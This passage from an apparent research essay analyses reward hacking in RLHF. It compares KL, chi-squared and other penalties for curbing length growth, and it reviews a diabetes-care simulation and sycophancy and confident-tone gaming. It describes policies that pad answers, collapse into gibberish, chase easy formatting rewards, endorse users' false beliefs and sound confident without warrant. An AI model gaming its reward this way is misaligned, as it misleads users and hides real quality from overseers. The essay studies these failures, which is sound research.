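| Padded | 30% | 63% | 72% | more than 99.99% |
| Gibberish | 0.0001% | 34% | 0.0008% | 0.0008% |

The chi-squared penalty and the quantilizer both eliminate almost all the gibberish, but produce more padding than the KL penalty does. A larger coefficient would reduce the padding, but also every other improvement. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, only the flawed reward determines which one the KL-penalized optimum favors. The same is true of a chi-squared penalty.

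Laidlaw and colleagues do prove a guarantee that covers errors related to quality, including length bias. Let r be the correlation between the score and true quality on the reference model's answers, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence))

The formula rules out a loss of quality only when r is high. If scores are normally distributed and the policy raises the average by one standard deviation, which takes half a nat of KL divergence, r must be at least 0.65. For a gain of two standard deviations, r must be at least 0.96. Even when the guarantee applies, it ensures only that the policy is no worse than the reference model, so a policy could satisfy it with answers that are slightly better and twice as long.

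The RLHF experiment used a larger reward model's score as the measure of true quality. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without any penalty reduced this to 9.16. The median score was 16.81 for the best KL-penalized runs and 16.94 for the best chi-squared runs, which also varied less between seeds. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between them was small. The larger reward model may also favor long answers, so these scores can't show whether either penalty limited length.

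#### Small steps toward an unusual outcome

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations policies reach, not just the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step because the score counted the cost of treatment. Each dose was close to normal, but blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalties on individual actions did not improve on the starting policy, while penalties on the situations reached cut the loss by about a third.

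For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent, so this change wouldn't affect length growth. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models trained over many turns or with tools. A series of individually ordinary steps could then lead to an outcome that the reference model almost never reaches, and a penalty on outcomes would be more likely to discourage this than a penalty on single steps.

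#### Methods that look at something other than rarity

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that are atypical for the model before best-of-n selection. Ordinary padding is typical, so it should avoid this penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces the token-level KL penalty with a limit on how far the distribution of answers moves in the reward model's compressed internal representation. This is meant to give the policy more freedom. Length helps predict which answers people prefer, so the compressed representation may well preserve it, and moderately longer answers could remain within the limit.

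*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes penalizing large gradients during training. This method is more promising for length because it doesn't depend on how unusual an answer is. It did better than a KL penalty, especially with weak reward models, and kept a policy from concentrating on an easy formatting reward at the expense of correct answers. Formatting resembles length more than gibberish does, so the method is worth testing directly on length.

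Another approach is to train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* takes the worst case over all rewards with a given correlation to the score, and has a version for rewards that depend linearly on known features. If a developer listed length as a feature, the worst case could include a reward that penalizes length, and training would then discourage length growth. But a developer who already suspects that length is a problem can also penalize it directly.

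### Did soft optimization fail?

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its reference model, but it can't correct a reward model that is wrong about text the reference model often writes. Length growth can therefore happen while the penalty is working as designed. The policy stayed near its reference model while the score rose, and on WebGPT almost none of the gain remained among answers of similar length. This would show that soft optimization doesn't work only if most of the added text were worthless and the designers had expected the penalty to keep the score accurate on ordinary text. Most of the added text was worthless in some experiments but not in others, and the penalty can't meet the second expectation.

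Others could see length growth as the kind of mild, visible failure that soft optimization was meant to allow in place of worse ones. Training without the KL penalty can end in gibberish, while the penalized policy writes readable answers that are too long. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking only if its true quality falls below the reference model's, so a policy that pads its answers but still improves slightly doesn't qualify.

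This more favorable reading holds only if every common fault of the reference model would be tolerable in every answer. A fault in 20% of answers can become five times as common, and one in 1% of answers can become a hundred times as common with a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats. Padding in every answer would be tolerable for most uses. It wastes readers' time and computing power, but anyone can see it, and developers can measure it by counting words. The case for soft optimization is weaker if the reference model has common faults that are more harmful or harder to notice.

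#### Sycophancy and confident tone

Sycophancy probably belongs in the same class as length. The behavior Shapira and colleagues studied is endorsing a user's false belief. Suppose the reference model does this in 30% of its answers to prompts that reveal such a belief, and the reward model gives the endorsing answers an extra 0.5 points. At a beta of 0.25, the best policy endorses the belief 76% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.45 nats. If the reference model did so only 0.1% of the time, the same extra reward would raise the rate to 0.7%.

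Agreeing with the user may also correlate with quality in ordinary conversations, because users are often right. But even a frequent fault becomes more common only if the reward model gives higher scores to responses that contain it.

Soft optimization also permits gaming through a confident tone, because the reference model often writes without hedging and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A model's stated confidence can be some guide to whether it is right, but, like length, it stops being informative once the policy produces it regardless of content. Misplaced confidence is harder to notice than padding because a reader has to know the right answer to recognize it.
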